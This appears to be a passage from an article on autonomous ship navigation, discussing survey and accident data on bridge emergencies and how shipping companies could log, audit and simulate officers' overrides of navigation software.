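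Of the 47 masters surveyed, 38 had answered emergency calls to the bridge, an average of about 11 times each. Presumably few of these roughly 400 emergencies ended in an accident that anyone investigated. Wróbel and colleagues point out that knowledge of such rare situations may exist only in seafarers' memories. None of the masters listed fire among the usual reasons for a call, but some mentioned it when the researchers asked about their most stressful one.

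Statistics about rule violations have the same problem. Aylward and colleagues cite accident data in which violations of the traffic rules caused 56 percent of collisions. The data leave out the times when ships agreed to depart from the rules and passed safely, so they can't show whether it is dangerous to agree on a maneuver that breaks a rule, as the three officers wanted to do.

Harmful overrides can also go unrecorded, because nobody will write a report if an officer interrupts a good maneuver and the ship merely takes a longer route. Accident reports are therefore poor evidence of how often override helps or harms, but very good evidence of how it can fail. The NTSB questioned the officers about what they had seen and when, and learned that the chief officer never confirmed the buoy by sight.

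The logs that the new code calls for could fill part of the gap if someone examines them before the 30-day minimum runs out. Da Luz argues that the experience-building phase should study near misses and failed interventions instead of just counting voyages without casualties. He also wants it to test handovers between control centers, weak communications, and overrides under time pressure.

Shipping companies could also audit a random sample of encounters between ships, as hospitals and shops can audit their own cases. They could replay the logged traffic in a simulator, let the software carry out its own maneuver, and compare the result with what the officer did. The replay would be approximate, because other ships might have reacted differently to the software's maneuver. But if the simulated ship comes within a few meters of a ferry while the officer passed half a mile away, the company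 can be fairly confident that the override helped.
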